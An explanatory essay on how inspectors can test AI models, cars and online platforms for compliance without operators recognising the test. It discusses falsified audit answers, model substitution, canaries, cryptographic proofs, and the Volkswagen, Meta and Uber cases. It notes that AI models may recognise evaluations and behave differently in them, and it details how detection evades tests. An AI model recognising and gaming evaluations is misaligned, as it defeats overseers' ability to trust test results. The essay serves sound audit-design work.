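# Testing autonomous systems for compliance without showing the operator the test

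## The inspector, the operator and what each keeps secret

Compliance testing checks whether a product or system obeys a rule that applies to it, such as an exhaust limit for cars or a ban on certain outputs from an AI model. The inspector is the regulator, auditor or outside evaluator who does the checking. The operator is the party that owns or runs the system. An autonomous system acts on software that its operator can change at any time, and it often runs on hardware that only the operator controls. An inspector therefore usually needs the operator's help to test it, and the operator can see the test when it arrives.

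Suppose a regulator has 400 test questions for a model that decides loan applications and runs only in its operator's data centre. The questions describe 200 applicants from each of two demographic groups. The operating rule, the requirement the system must meet in use, limits how far the two groups' approval rates may differ. The regulator sends the questions and the operator sends back the answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of those answers an operator must falsify to pass. With 200 questions per group, changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by 0.005, so an operator whose gap is 0.01 over the limit needs to change two. In general, the minimum is the amount by which the gap exceeds the limit, multiplied by the number of questions in the smaller group and rounded up.

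A gap of 0.01 is too small to measure with 400 questions, because chance alone can easily move the result by 0.05. But by the same arithmetic, hiding an excess of 0.10, which is large enough to matter, takes 20 changed answers out of 400.

### Four questions about one result

Before relying on the answers, the regulator has to know that the right system gave them, that the operator ran it faithfully, that the test stayed hidden, and that the result holds in ordinary use. An operator can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others.

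Substitution means answering a test with a different system from the one that serves users. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the usual substitutes for a large language model: a smaller model of the same family, a compressed copy, a retrained variant, or another company's model. The operator may switch models by accident. A switch is harder to catch if it happens only some of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies services that answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper model. If that fraction is one in twenty, 380 of the regulator's 400 answers would still come from the right model. A mismatch does not prove cheating, because an honest operator may run the correct model with different settings from the inspector's.

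Faithful running is a separate matter because, as in the loan example, the right model can be on the right machine while someone edits its answers on the way out. One defence is the canary, a test question whose true answer the inspector already knows. Under the formula that Godinot and colleagues use, 20 canaries that the operator cannot tell from the other questions have about a 64 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsifies 20 of 400 answers. If the operator falsifies only two, the chance drops to about 10 per cent.

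Whether the test stayed hidden affects both of these checks, since an operator who can pick out the canaries will simply answer them truthfully.

A test result may be accurate without showing how a system behaves in ordinary use. The European Union's voluntary code for makers of the most capable AI models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), separates "internal validity" from "external validity". The first concerns whether the result is accurate in the test setting, which includes keeping test data out of training. The second concerns whether the result represents behaviour outside that setting. Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, said it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative much beyond the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models recognise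 tests and behave differently in them, which keeping the test from the operator does not prevent.

### What an inspector can hide

A test procedure is everything that defines a test: its inputs, timing, place, scoring method and pass mark. An inspector can try to hide that a test is happening at all, when it happens, what it contains, or how she will score it.

Hiding the test's existence gives the most protection, because an operator who cannot tell inspectors from customers has to treat them alike. An inspector might open an ordinary account, but the questions must look ordinary too. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot specially constructed queries and send only those to the model it claims to offer. Official audits rarely have this protection, since regulators typically announce them. Volkswagen had to fit its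 cars with a defeat device, software that detected test conditions and made the cars comply only then. An AI developer would rarely need to detect a test, because it usually knows about every test of its model in advance.

An operator that knows an inspection will come but not when must either comply all the time or risk being caught. The roles are almost reversed when AI models are evaluated before release. The company decides when testing starts, and Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

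An operator who knows how a test is scored may be able to defeat it even if the inspector hides its contents, which is what most people mean by keeping a test secret. Suppose an operator learns that the inspector will measure only the share of harmful posts that a filter catches. The operator could then score 100 per cent with a filter that blocks every post.

The rule can be public even if the test is secret. A learner driver knows the traffic laws but not the route the examiner will choose. In the loan example, the rule covers all applicants, and the 400 questions are one sample from that population. An operator who obeys the rule across the population has no need to see the sample, except to guard against an unlucky draw.

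The inspector can quantify that risk. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a fairness audit in which she draws questions at random and passes the model if the measured gap exceeds the limit by no more than 2δ, where δ is a margin she chooses. The chance of failing a compliant model is then at most 4e^(−2nδ²), where n is the size of the smaller group, and if the model passes, she can conclude with the same chance of error that the true gap exceeds the limit by at most 4δ. For δ = 0.01 and a 5 per cent chance of error, she needs about 22,000 questions per group. With 200 per group, the same error rate requires a δ above 0.10, and she can conclude from a pass only that the true gap exceeds the limit by at most about 0.42. These are worst-case bounds, and the error in real samples is usually smaller. Secrecy keeps the operator from preparing for the sample, but the inspector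 still needs a large enough sample to measure the gap precisely.

### Careless, strategic and deceptive operators

How much an inspector has to hide depends on what she fears from the operator.

A careless operator lets test data leak into training without meaning any harm. The model has then been trained on the test questions, so its score overstates its ability or compliance. This problem, called contamination, is the best documented of the dangers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 language models.

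A strategic operator tunes its system to the test, or chooses the system that does best on it. The operator can do this without any of the system's answers being false. Trask and colleagues give the example of a leading AI company that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the score of the best one.

A deceptive operator falsifies replies or substitutes another system. Godinot and colleagues base their analysis on such an operator, a company that would rather flip answers than pay to fix its model and is free to flip any answers it likes. They chose this as a worst case, not as an estimate of how companies usually behave.

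If an operator is only careless, the inspector just needs to keep the test questions out of the operator's stored data. A strategic operator must also be kept from learning the scoring method or seeing enough past tests to predict the next one. If the operator may be deceptive, the inspector needs evidence showing which system answered and that nobody altered the answers. Inspectors seldom know which kind of operator they face, and a large company can be careless in one department and strategic in another.

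### The mutual-privacy problem

The secrets discussed so far belong to the inspector, but the operator also has many. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines the resulting conflict. Each party has information it wants to keep from the other and information it needs from the other. There is a privacy problem when one party needs information that the other wants to keep secret, and the problem is mutual when this happens in both directions.

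| What | Who hides it | Why hide it | Why the other side wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Operator | Training cost tens of millions of dollars; thieves could misuse the model | Access to a model's internals allows stronger tests |
| Architecture, training and sampling methods | Operator | Competitors could copy them | They help to explain odd behaviour |
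| Training data | Operator | Cost, users' privacy, copyright claims | The inspector can check for contamination |
| Exact version | Operator | It may give away other details, or expose a swap | The inspector can check that users get the tested model |
| Safeguards, and versions without them | Operator | Details help people to evade the safeguards | A version without safeguards reveals full capabilities |
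| Test questions | Inspector | Contamination; some contain hazardous information | The operator can check that the inspector stays within agreed limits |
| Methods and metrics | Inspector | The operator could tune the model to them | The operator could help to improve the test |

If a test contains hazardous information, that is a reason to keep it secret even when the inspector trusts the operator completely. In an article that UK AISI summarises, Canada's AI safety institute argues for being open about an evaluation's purpose and method but withholding details such as test sets on chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

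The two columns of reasons in the table are not equally strong. Bucknall and colleagues concede that an operator may have no explicit need to see the test questions. It needs assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and handles secrets safely, and the obvious way to get that is to watch the evaluator work. In negotiations over "embedded" evaluators, who work inside an AI company, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that the evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, and one proposed remedy was to have company employees observe them at work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. An employee who watches closely enough to protect the company's secrets will probably see the test as well. Much of the conflict would disappear if the operator could get its assurance another way.

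Bucknall and colleagues answer two objections to secret tests. The first is that nobody can judge the quality of a test they can't see. They find this compelling, and suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators and that tests on less sensitive subjects could be more open. The second is that operators know their own models best and could help. Anthropic made this point after an early audit by the group now called METR, writing that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the operator can instead give evaluators more access and information, even if they then spend time rediscovering what the company already knew. That reply is weaker when time is short. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. An evaluators'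 standard describes 20 or more as often necessary.

### Contracts and no-logging promises

Evaluators and companies usually manage these conflicts by making promises. Evaluators sign confidentiality terms. Reuters saw one contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Companies that sign the EU code promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission, where doing so would undermine the tests.

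A contract deters a breach that the injured party can discover, but an evaluator who sends questions to a model through the operator's interface gives the operator a readable copy and cannot see what happens to it. If the questions reach a training set, the only sign may be a better score the next year. Some companies offer "zero data retention", a setting under which they promise not to keep requests, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, evidently had the same doubt, since they tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

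Promises of secrecy can also be broken unintentionally. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos, sent AI services nearly two million requests containing unique, traceable links and credentials. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that strangers opened some of the links days later, even though the requests carried a zero-retention setting. The failures involved hosting companies and resellers that pass requests along, so they are weak evidence about a direct agreement between an evaluator and a model's developer, but they show that a privacy setting can fail to bind everyone who handles a request.

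An evaluator could avoid all this by running the model on her own computers. But then the operator has to trust her with the weights, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights simply to protect a benchmark. Most evaluators can't insist on this arrangement either, because where testing is voluntary, an operator that dislikes the terms can refuse to be tested.

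### Commitment, attestation and zero-knowledge proof

Some technical methods replace part of this trust with something that the other side can check.

A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a file or model that lets anyone check later that it has not changed. It is like a prediction you leave with a friend in a sealed envelope before a match, which your friend cannot read and you cannot rewrite once you know the score. An operator can commit to a model before the test, and an inspector can commit to her questions so that nobody later accuses her of choosing them to get a result. The commitment does not show whether the model or questions are any good, or whether the operator uses the same model on its customers.

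Attestation is a chip's signed statement of exactly which software it is running. It works like the official seal on a taxi meter. The passenger cannot inspect the mechanism but need not trust the driver, because an outside office checked the meter and sealed it. The passenger must trust that office, just as anyone relying on attestation must trust the chip's manufacturer. Someone must still examine the software to learn whether it does anything objectionable.

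A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, a colour-blind man has two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again, and a friend tells him whether he swapped them. Someone who was guessing would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row, so 20 right answers convince him that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red. An operator could similarly prove that a model it had committed to produced certain answers, without showing the model. The two zero-knowledge auditing schemes that Bucknall and colleagues examined protect the operator's secrets but not the inspector's, because both let the operator see the whole audit.

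Hiding the questions from the operator requires other tools. One is the secure enclave, a part of a chip that encrypts its memory to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. Another is private information retrieval, which lets someone read entries from a database without its owner learning which ones. The regulator could ask the operator to answer far more than 400 questions, then use this method to read only the 400 answers she wanted.

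## Volkswagen: software that recognised a published test

Before 2015, car regulators in the United States and Europe made almost everything about their main emissions test public. The car stood on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. It ran through a fixed sequence of speeds while laboratory instruments sampled its exhaust. The American sequence, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 kilometres. The European one, the NEDC, lasts 1,180 seconds and covers 10.9 kilometres. Anyone could look up the required speed at each second. The American rules also required a laboratory temperature between 20 and 30 °C and the air conditioning to be off.

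In *How They Did It*, a 2017 analysis of engine software, Contag, Li and colleagues point out that standard, public test conditions let an independent party carry out the test transparently and fairly. But a manufacturer that knows the exact conditions can build a car that behaves differently under them, which engineers call "cycle beating".

American regulators did require checks on cars already in use, but these repeated the standard cycles on the same rollers, using cars that had been driven at least 50,000 miles. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) noted in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that no American rule required emissions tests of passenger cars on the road, although heavy vehicles already had a comparable requirement.

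### How the software recognised the rollers

Diesel engines produce soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, and reducing one tends to increase the other. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine cuts NOx sharply, but the engine then makes more soot, which wears out the filter that catches it. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, though the company had to make it last 120,000. If the engine cut NOx this way only during tests, the filter would last longer.

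On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen a notice of violation. The notice alleged that four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 contained software that circumvented the emissions standards, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that cars with this defeat device emitted up to 40 times the NOx limit in normal driving. Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million American cars (Yacobucci 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*).

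Contag and colleagues worked out how the detection functioned from technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts had been trading online and copies of the engine software, some of them from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops. The documents bear the copyright of Bosch, which made the engine computer and wrote its code. Volkswagen then set the parameters for each model. The part of the software that recognised tests was labelled "customer-specific acoustic condition".

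When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The limits were so wide that almost any start met them, except one high in the mountains. The software then compared the distance driven with the time elapsed. Each pair of curves it stored gave the smallest and largest distance a car on a known test cycle could have covered by each moment. Once the car strayed outside a pair of curves, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the trip. For example, a driver who joins a motorway and holds 110 km/h covers 18 kilometres in ten minutes, a distance that takes half an hour on the FTP-75 test cycle. After the software had ruled out every test on its list, it switched the engine to its dirtier road settings.

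The software therefore treated every trip as a test until the driving showed otherwise. This was the safer error for Volkswagen, because running cleanly on an ordinary trip used a little extra fuel and added some wear to the filter, while high emissions during a test could have lost the company its approval.

The detection became more elaborate over time, going from five pairs of curves in 2007 to ten later. In a few versions released in December 2014, three of the pairs also had a steering-wheel check. If the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees from the centre for over a second, the software also ruled out the corresponding tests, because a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered. California had already begun investigating Volkswagen's emissions by then.

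Contag and colleagues wrote a program to search for such curves. It found them in 406 of the 924 software versions it could analyse, and in 333 of those at least one pair was active.

Cruder methods also worked. In the Fiat 500X, Contag and colleagues found what they considered a defeat device based on a timer. The car cleaned its NOx-trapping catalyst less often after the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, by which time the European test cycle, which takes less than 20 minutes, would be over. Fiat Chrysler had denied in February 2016 that its diesels could detect a laboratory test, and it had not acknowledged the device when the analysis appeared. From 1991 to 1995, some of General Motors' Cadillacs burned a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This cured a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit, which regulators missed because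 they tested with the air conditioning off. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

### The West Virginia road study

Researchers already knew that diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. On its test routes, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that their NOx emissions averaged four to seven times the European limits. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, then hired a team at West Virginia University to measure emissions from European-style diesels in the United States. The award was about $69,000, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

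Thompson and colleagues tested three cars, which their report called A, B and C. A and B had the same two-litre engine, but A removed NOx by storing it in a catalyst and B by neutralising it with injected urea. C was heavier, with a three-litre engine and a urea system. The team rented A and C from rental agencies and got B from a private owner, so no manufacturer had a chance to prepare the cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst polluters as Volkswagens.

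The team fitted each car with a portable Horiba analyser, which measured the gases and the flow of exhaust at the tailpipe. They drove five routes in California, most of them twice per car. The routes were a motorway near Los Angeles, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road that climbed about 1,000 metres.

The American limit for these cars was 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre. The table gives the average for each car and route, with the multiple of the limit in brackets.

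| Test | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.614 (14×) | 0.344 (8×) | 0.048 (1.1×) |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 (23×) | 0.809 (19×) | 0.070 (1.6×) |
| Mountain road | 1.505 (35×) | 0.671 (16×) | 0.409 (10×) |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 (34×) | 0.675 (16×) | not driven |
| San Francisco streets | not driven | 0.815 (19×) | 0.053 (1.2×) |
| FTP-75 on rollers | 0.022 (0.5×) | 0.016 (0.4×) | not tested |

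The last row comes from California's own certification laboratory, where cars A and B both passed comfortably. The Los Angeles street route largely follows the roads on which engineers based the American test cycle, yet car A emitted about 45 times as much NOx there as on the laboratory's rollers, and car B about 50 times as much.

Neither the road conditions nor the portable analyser seems to explain the gap. The equipment and people on board made A and B between 150 and 190 kilograms heavier than in the laboratory, and real roads have hills, both of which could have raised emissions. But every road run began with a warm engine, which should have lowered them. When the team ran the portable analyser alongside the laboratory's instruments for car B, it measured slightly less NOx than they did. Car C, which used the same type of technology as B, stayed close to the limit everywhere except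 on the mountain road.

The team also drove car B nearly 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged six times the limit. They fell below the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control set at about 120 km/h, so the car was capable of meeting the limit on the road.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that car B might have too small a catalyst, or might inject less urea so that owners could refill the tank less often, and they warned against generalising from three cars. The two agencies investigated the discrepancy in the measurements further. According to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions*, they demanded an explanation from Volkswagen, which admitted to the defeat devices in September 2015, sixteen months after the report.

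### Tests that manufacturers could not look up

A week after the notice of violation, EPA (2015) wrote to car manufacturers telling them to expect extra tests besides the standard cycles, using any driving conditions that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal operation and use". The letter did not list the tests. Christopher Grundler, who ran the agency's transport office, said "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are" on a call with reporters, as quoted by NACS.

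The agency needed no new law for this. Its letter relied on an existing regulation that allowed it to test any vehicle at a place of its choosing when looking for a defeat device, but until then manufacturers had been able to predict what it would do. The agency warned that the new tests might make certification take longer, and Autocar's *VW emissions scandal* reported that manufacturers would probably get their test cars back with more miles on them than usual. The agency also began recruiting cars from the road, and planned with California and Canada to test every light diesel model on the market, according to *EPA to test other diesels*.

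Europe had started looking for a better test before the scandal. Thompson and colleagues describe a European Commission working group that spent two years assessing the options and considered two promising. One was to keep the rollers but generate a random driving cycle for each test. The other was to measure cars on the road with portable instruments. ICCT (2014) reported that by October 2014 the group was preparing to add road testing to the approval of new cars.

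The road test became compulsory for new types of car in September 2017, alongside the laboratory test. The rules don't prescribe a route, but the trip must last 90 to 120 minutes and include town, country and motorway driving in roughly equal shares. The traffic, weather and hills differ each time. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road, a margin that the EU later tightened. In October 2026 new types of car still come under these Euro 6 rules. As adopted in 2024, their successor, Euro 7, keeps road testing and applies to new types from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later.

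A manufacturer still knows when its car is being tested for approval. But it can no longer predict the exact sequence of speeds, and the car has to perform under conditions close to those customers drive in.

### What the new tests found elsewhere

Volkswagen was an extreme case of a common problem. After the scandal broke, the British, German and French governments road-tested almost 150 diesel models. According to an article from the University of Michigan, about 90 per cent exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, and on average the cars emitted more than six times the limit.

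Most of these manufacturers avoided Volkswagen's fate, partly because they hadn't hidden their devices. They claimed the devices were legal. American law permits a device that weakens emissions controls if, for instance, the engine needs it to start or the car needs it to avoid damage. ICCT (2016) found that the European exemptions were effectively identical. The main differences were in disclosure and penalties. An American applicant had to list every such device, state which conditions it sensed and justify it.

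Road measurements alone can show that a car pollutes heavily on a cold day, but not whether its software is protecting the engine or saving the manufacturer money. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* presents a seven-step series of vehicle tests that can help narrow the question by finding suspicious changes in how a car controls its emissions. It illustrates the tests on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars.

Reading the code is more direct than testing a car on the rollers of a dynamometer. The program that Contag and colleagues wrote analysed a typical software version in less than two minutes, at least a hundred times faster than a dynamometer session. But it looked for Volkswagen's kind of curves and could not have found Fiat's timer. An inspector would also need a copy of the software that runs in customers' cars. Kirill Levchenko, Contag's co-author, said in a UC San Diego news release that "dynamometer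 testing is just not enough anymore."

### Would a secret cycle have been enough?

If regulators had kept testing cars on rollers but stopped publishing the test speeds, they would probably have caught most of Volkswagen's cars. An unfamiliar cycle would eventually have gone outside all the curves stored in the software, the engine would have switched to its road settings, and the laboratory would have measured the resulting emissions.

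A secret test cycle would not have caught the Fiat unless it lasted longer than 26 minutes and 40 seconds. It might also have missed the Volkswagens with the steering check. One of the curve pairs in their software was loose enough to fit ten known test cycles, so it might well have fitted an eleventh, and the steering wheel would have stayed straight whatever speeds the regulator chose. Europe's option of a random laboratory cycle had the same weakness, because changing the speeds does not remove other signs that the car is in a laboratory.

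On the road those signals disappear, because the car is in ordinary use. The West Virginia team's results were protected because the cars were on real streets and no manufacturer knew a test was happening. The team had not relied on a secret cycle, and one of its routes was close to the best-known test route in the country.

It also mattered that the team brought their own instruments. Before the road tests, they had checked each car's engine computer for fault codes and found no problem in any of the three. In cars A and B, the same computer was weakening the emissions controls. The inspectors also needed to take their independent measurements in ordinary use, because both Volkswagens passed in California's laboratory, which had its own instruments too.

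Secrecy is still useful in road tests. If regulators published one fixed route and always used it, manufacturers could design software to recognise that too. Varying the trip keeps the road test from becoming another standard cycle.

The drawback of testing on the road is that results are less repeatable. On the motorway route, car A emitted 0.41 grams per kilometre on one run and 0.81 on the next, when it met rush-hour traffic and was also burning soot out of its filter. Emissions of 15 times the limit are clearly excessive despite that much variation, but an inspector can conclude very little from car C's single motorway run, at 1.1 times the limit.

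Apart from whether secret tests are legally fair, manufacturers also object that engineers have to design a car to a known standard and can't design to a test that nobody has described. Fiat Chrysler made a related complaint when the West Virginia laboratory road-tested two of its diesels, apparently for a law firm that was suing it. In a statement carried by Automotive Testing Technology International, the company questioned whether the results could be compared with those from the laboratory procedures that the EPA required.

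The usual reply is that the rules stayed public even though the test did not, as with the learner driver's exam. Those rules included the ban on defeat devices, which already covered conditions that a driver could reasonably expect in normal use.

I think this reply is right about Volkswagen, but it is too quick as a general answer.

The American limit applied to the published cycle, and no rule limited how much NOx a car could emit on a mountain road. Car C emitted ten times the cycle's limit there, but its manufacturer could fairly have objected that it had been given no limit to meet on such a road. Europe's road test has a published limit for road driving and a published range of trips to which it applies. Engineers therefore know what to design for, even though they can't know which trip will be used for the test.

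## Meta and Uber: platforms that recognised the inspector

Volkswagen's software inferred from speed, distance and sometimes the steering wheel whether a car was in a laboratory. An online platform can recognise an inspector more easily, because an inspector who searches it or orders from it has to send it a request, often from an account with a name and payment card attached. In 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, used people's searches to predict which adverts Japanese regulators would look for. In 2014 the ride-hailing company Uber identified individual officials and refused them cars.

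### Meta's Ad Library in Japan

Meta's Ad Library, opened in 2018, is a public database where anyone can search for adverts on Meta's platforms by keyword. Japanese regulators began searching it because they were worried about fraudulent investment schemes and fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. In a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025), Jeff Horwitz used internal Meta documents to reconstruct what happened. One document called the regulators' searches a "simple test" of how well Meta tackled scams.

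Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched most often in the library to find scams. They repeatedly ran those searches and deleted fraudulent-looking adverts from both the library and the platforms. Within a few months, a memo reported that they had found fewer than 100 such adverts in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator told a local news outlet that fraudulent adverts were already decreasing. Japan did not introduce the rule Meta had feared, which would have required it to verify every advertiser's identity. Nobody has established that the cleaner search results caused that decision, and the ministry concerned declined to comment.

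Godinot and colleagues, who use the case to motivate their work on audits, write that Meta monitored the regulators' own keywords. The documents that Reuters described refer more generally to the most popular searches among Japanese users, which Meta could monitor without knowing which users were officials.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that removing scams from the library was not misleading, because the company was removing them from its platforms too. This does differ from Volkswagen's case, because the adverts Meta deleted could no longer cheat anyone, while Volkswagen's cars went back to polluting after the test.

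But the deletions made the search results a poor guide to how many scam adverts remained. Suppose 1,000 are running and a regulator's usual keywords find 50 of them. If the platform deletes those 50, the regulator's next search finds none, though 950 are still running. Stone also said that users' reports of scams had halved in a year. That would be better evidence because it doesn't depend on the choice of keywords, but the figure comes from the company and reflects all its work against scams.

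Staff also wrote in the documents that they wanted problematic adverts to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta then used the tactic in other countries, with a keyword list for each that staff said was "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". Reuters reported that this became part of a "playbook" for delaying compulsory verification. Meta disputed that reading of the documents in a reply to Blaze Media's *Meta accused of deleting scam ads to dodge government regulation*.

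Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8 per cent, or about $7.9 billion in 2024. In its tests in Taiwan and Singapore, which had made verification compulsory, verification immediately cut scam adverts by as much as 29 per cent. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue because its algorithms showed the blocked adverts more often to users in other countries. A regulator who measured scams only in Taiwan would have seen the fall there without detecting the harm that had moved abroad.

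In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's handling of scam adverts had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its investigation found millions of deceptive adverts that EU users had seen billions of times, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta rejected the finding and said it had removed 159 million scam adverts in the past year. The case concerns the company's risk assessments and safeguards, so it may not settle whether the cleaned searches misled regulators.

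### Uber's Greyball

Greyball was part of a program that Uber created to exclude people it thought were misusing its service. In March 2017 the New York Times revealed that Uber had also used it against officials in cities that had banned or restricted the company. Fortune (2017) described how the software could ignore or cancel requests from places near enforcement agencies and from accounts whose credit cards seemed to belong to government workers. Officials might see a fake version of the app with "ghost cars", or a message that no cars were available.

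The most detailed public record comes from Portland, Oregon, where Uber began operating without permits in December 2014. On 5 December a city official went to a concert hall and booked four Uber rides within half an hour. The driver cancelled each time. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to government officials, and had denied enforcement officers 29 rides in two weeks. Uber left on 21 December under an agreement with the city, but the accounts stayed tagged until Uber returned with a permit in April 2015.

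Uber defended the program as a way to refuse rides to people who broke its terms of service. According to the City of Portland auditor's office, its examples were people who wanted to hurt drivers and opponents who worked with officials on stings "meant to entrap drivers". The safety argument is reasonable for a tool of this kind, but it cannot explain why 16 of the 17 people on the Portland list were officials. The complaint about stings is closer to what happened, since officers were ordering cars to catch drivers because the service had no permit.

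Within a week of the newspaper's story, Uber prohibited the use of Greyball against local regulators, though its security chief warned that fully enforcing the ban would take time (Fortune, 2017). Portland's inquiry found no sign that Uber had evaded inspectors after April 2015, and the city closed it in September 2017 without finding further wrongdoing, according to Willamette Week's *City of Portland Concludes Investigation of Uber Without Any Findings of Further* (2017). The US Justice Department had meanwhile opened a criminal investigation, two sources told Reuters, whose story Fortune published as *Uber Is Under Investigation By the Justice Department* (2017).

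In September 2017, London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence, partly because Uber companies had used Greyball elsewhere. Uber said it had never used the software in London. A court granted the company a 15-month licence with strict conditions the following June, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018).

### How repeated searches wear out a test

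In both cases, the inspectors' own requests gave the operator information it could use against the next test. Anyone who searches the Ad Library for a celebrity's name shows Meta which adverts interest her. If she repeats the search a month later, the company has had a month to clean up the results. Meta eventually automated this by having its systems recheck every advert that appeared in a new library search, so a search could lead to the removal of an advert that the filters had missed.

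According to the Portland Mercury, 26 of the 29 requests that Uber refused in Portland came from a single account. Once Uber had tagged that account, inspectors could no longer use it to learn what service ordinary riders received.

The officer could tell something was wrong after four cancellations in a row, and the city reported them in a sworn statement to a federal court. A regulator who finds no scams in the Ad Library gets no such warning, because cleaned search results look exactly like those of a platform without scams. I think this makes Meta's method the more serious problem for inspectors, even though Uber's was more blatant.

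### Posing as an ordinary customer

To get past Greyball, an officer needs an account that looks like any other customer's. Her phone and payment card should have no visible connection to the city, and she should replace them before the operator learns to recognise them. The operator can still see her device, her payment details, and where and when she orders. If she takes six very short rides in an afternoon and checks every driver's papers, she will stand out whatever name is on the account.

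In April 2015, Portland's officers began inspecting drivers by hailing cars through the apps, taking short rides, and checking the driver's credentials and the vehicle. New rules prohibited the companies from blocking officials, but the bureau recognised that a company could obey the rules and still send its best drivers to any officer it identified. It therefore compared these rides with inspections at the airport, where officers walked up to waiting cars without using an app. Drivers failed on similar items and at similar rates in both kinds of inspection.

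This comparison works even if the inspector doesn't know whether the company has recognised her. It isn't conclusive, because airport drivers may differ from other drivers in ways that hide or imitate evasion. The bureau also looked at drivers' ages, length of service and passenger complaints. It conceded that finding no evidence of such a tool did not prove there was none.

Whether an inspector may pose as a customer depends on who she is. EU consumer law lets national authorities make test purchases under a cover identity where necessary. Academics and journalists have no such power. If they open accounts under false names, they usually break the platform's terms, and the platform can close the accounts or threaten to sue.

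Deception can also harm people who have nothing to do with the operator's decisions. A driver who accepts an inspector's booking may lose a better fare. The problem is worse for adverts. A regulator could test Meta's filters by submitting fake scam adverts, but if the filters failed, real people would see the adverts. She would therefore have to make them harmless and withdraw them quickly, and harmless adverts might be easier for Meta to recognise as a test.

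### Collecting what real users saw

An inspector can avoid making requests by asking users to share what the platform showed them, for example by sending screenshots or installing a browser extension that copies the adverts in their feeds. The operator then has no list of searches to imitate. If it doesn't know which users are taking part, it would have to clean up everyone's adverts to make theirs look clean.

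The platform may still be able to identify the volunteers, because a website can sometimes detect a browser extension. It can also object to the collection, as Facebook did in 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension gathered political adverts from volunteers. The company said the project broke its rules on automated collection and endangered users' privacy. Whatever the company's motive, this kind of research does raise a privacy concern, because a volunteer's feed may contain posts by friends who haven't agreed to share them. The usual precaution is to collect only the adverts and remove anything personal before storing them.

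Taiwan's government set up a portal where citizens can report fraudulent adverts, and built its own AI system to scan adverts on Meta's platform. The digital ministry told Reuters that its stricter rules had cut investment scam adverts by 96 per cent in a year. Citizens' reports alone cannot establish such a figure, because people report only the scams they recognise and may miss the more convincing ones.

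Consumer groups in Europe have run a narrower test by reporting illegal adverts to Meta, which rejected nearly 43 per cent of their reports, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*. This test measures how Meta handles complaints, and Meta can see who is complaining. If it learned to recognise the consumer groups, it could give their reports special attention.

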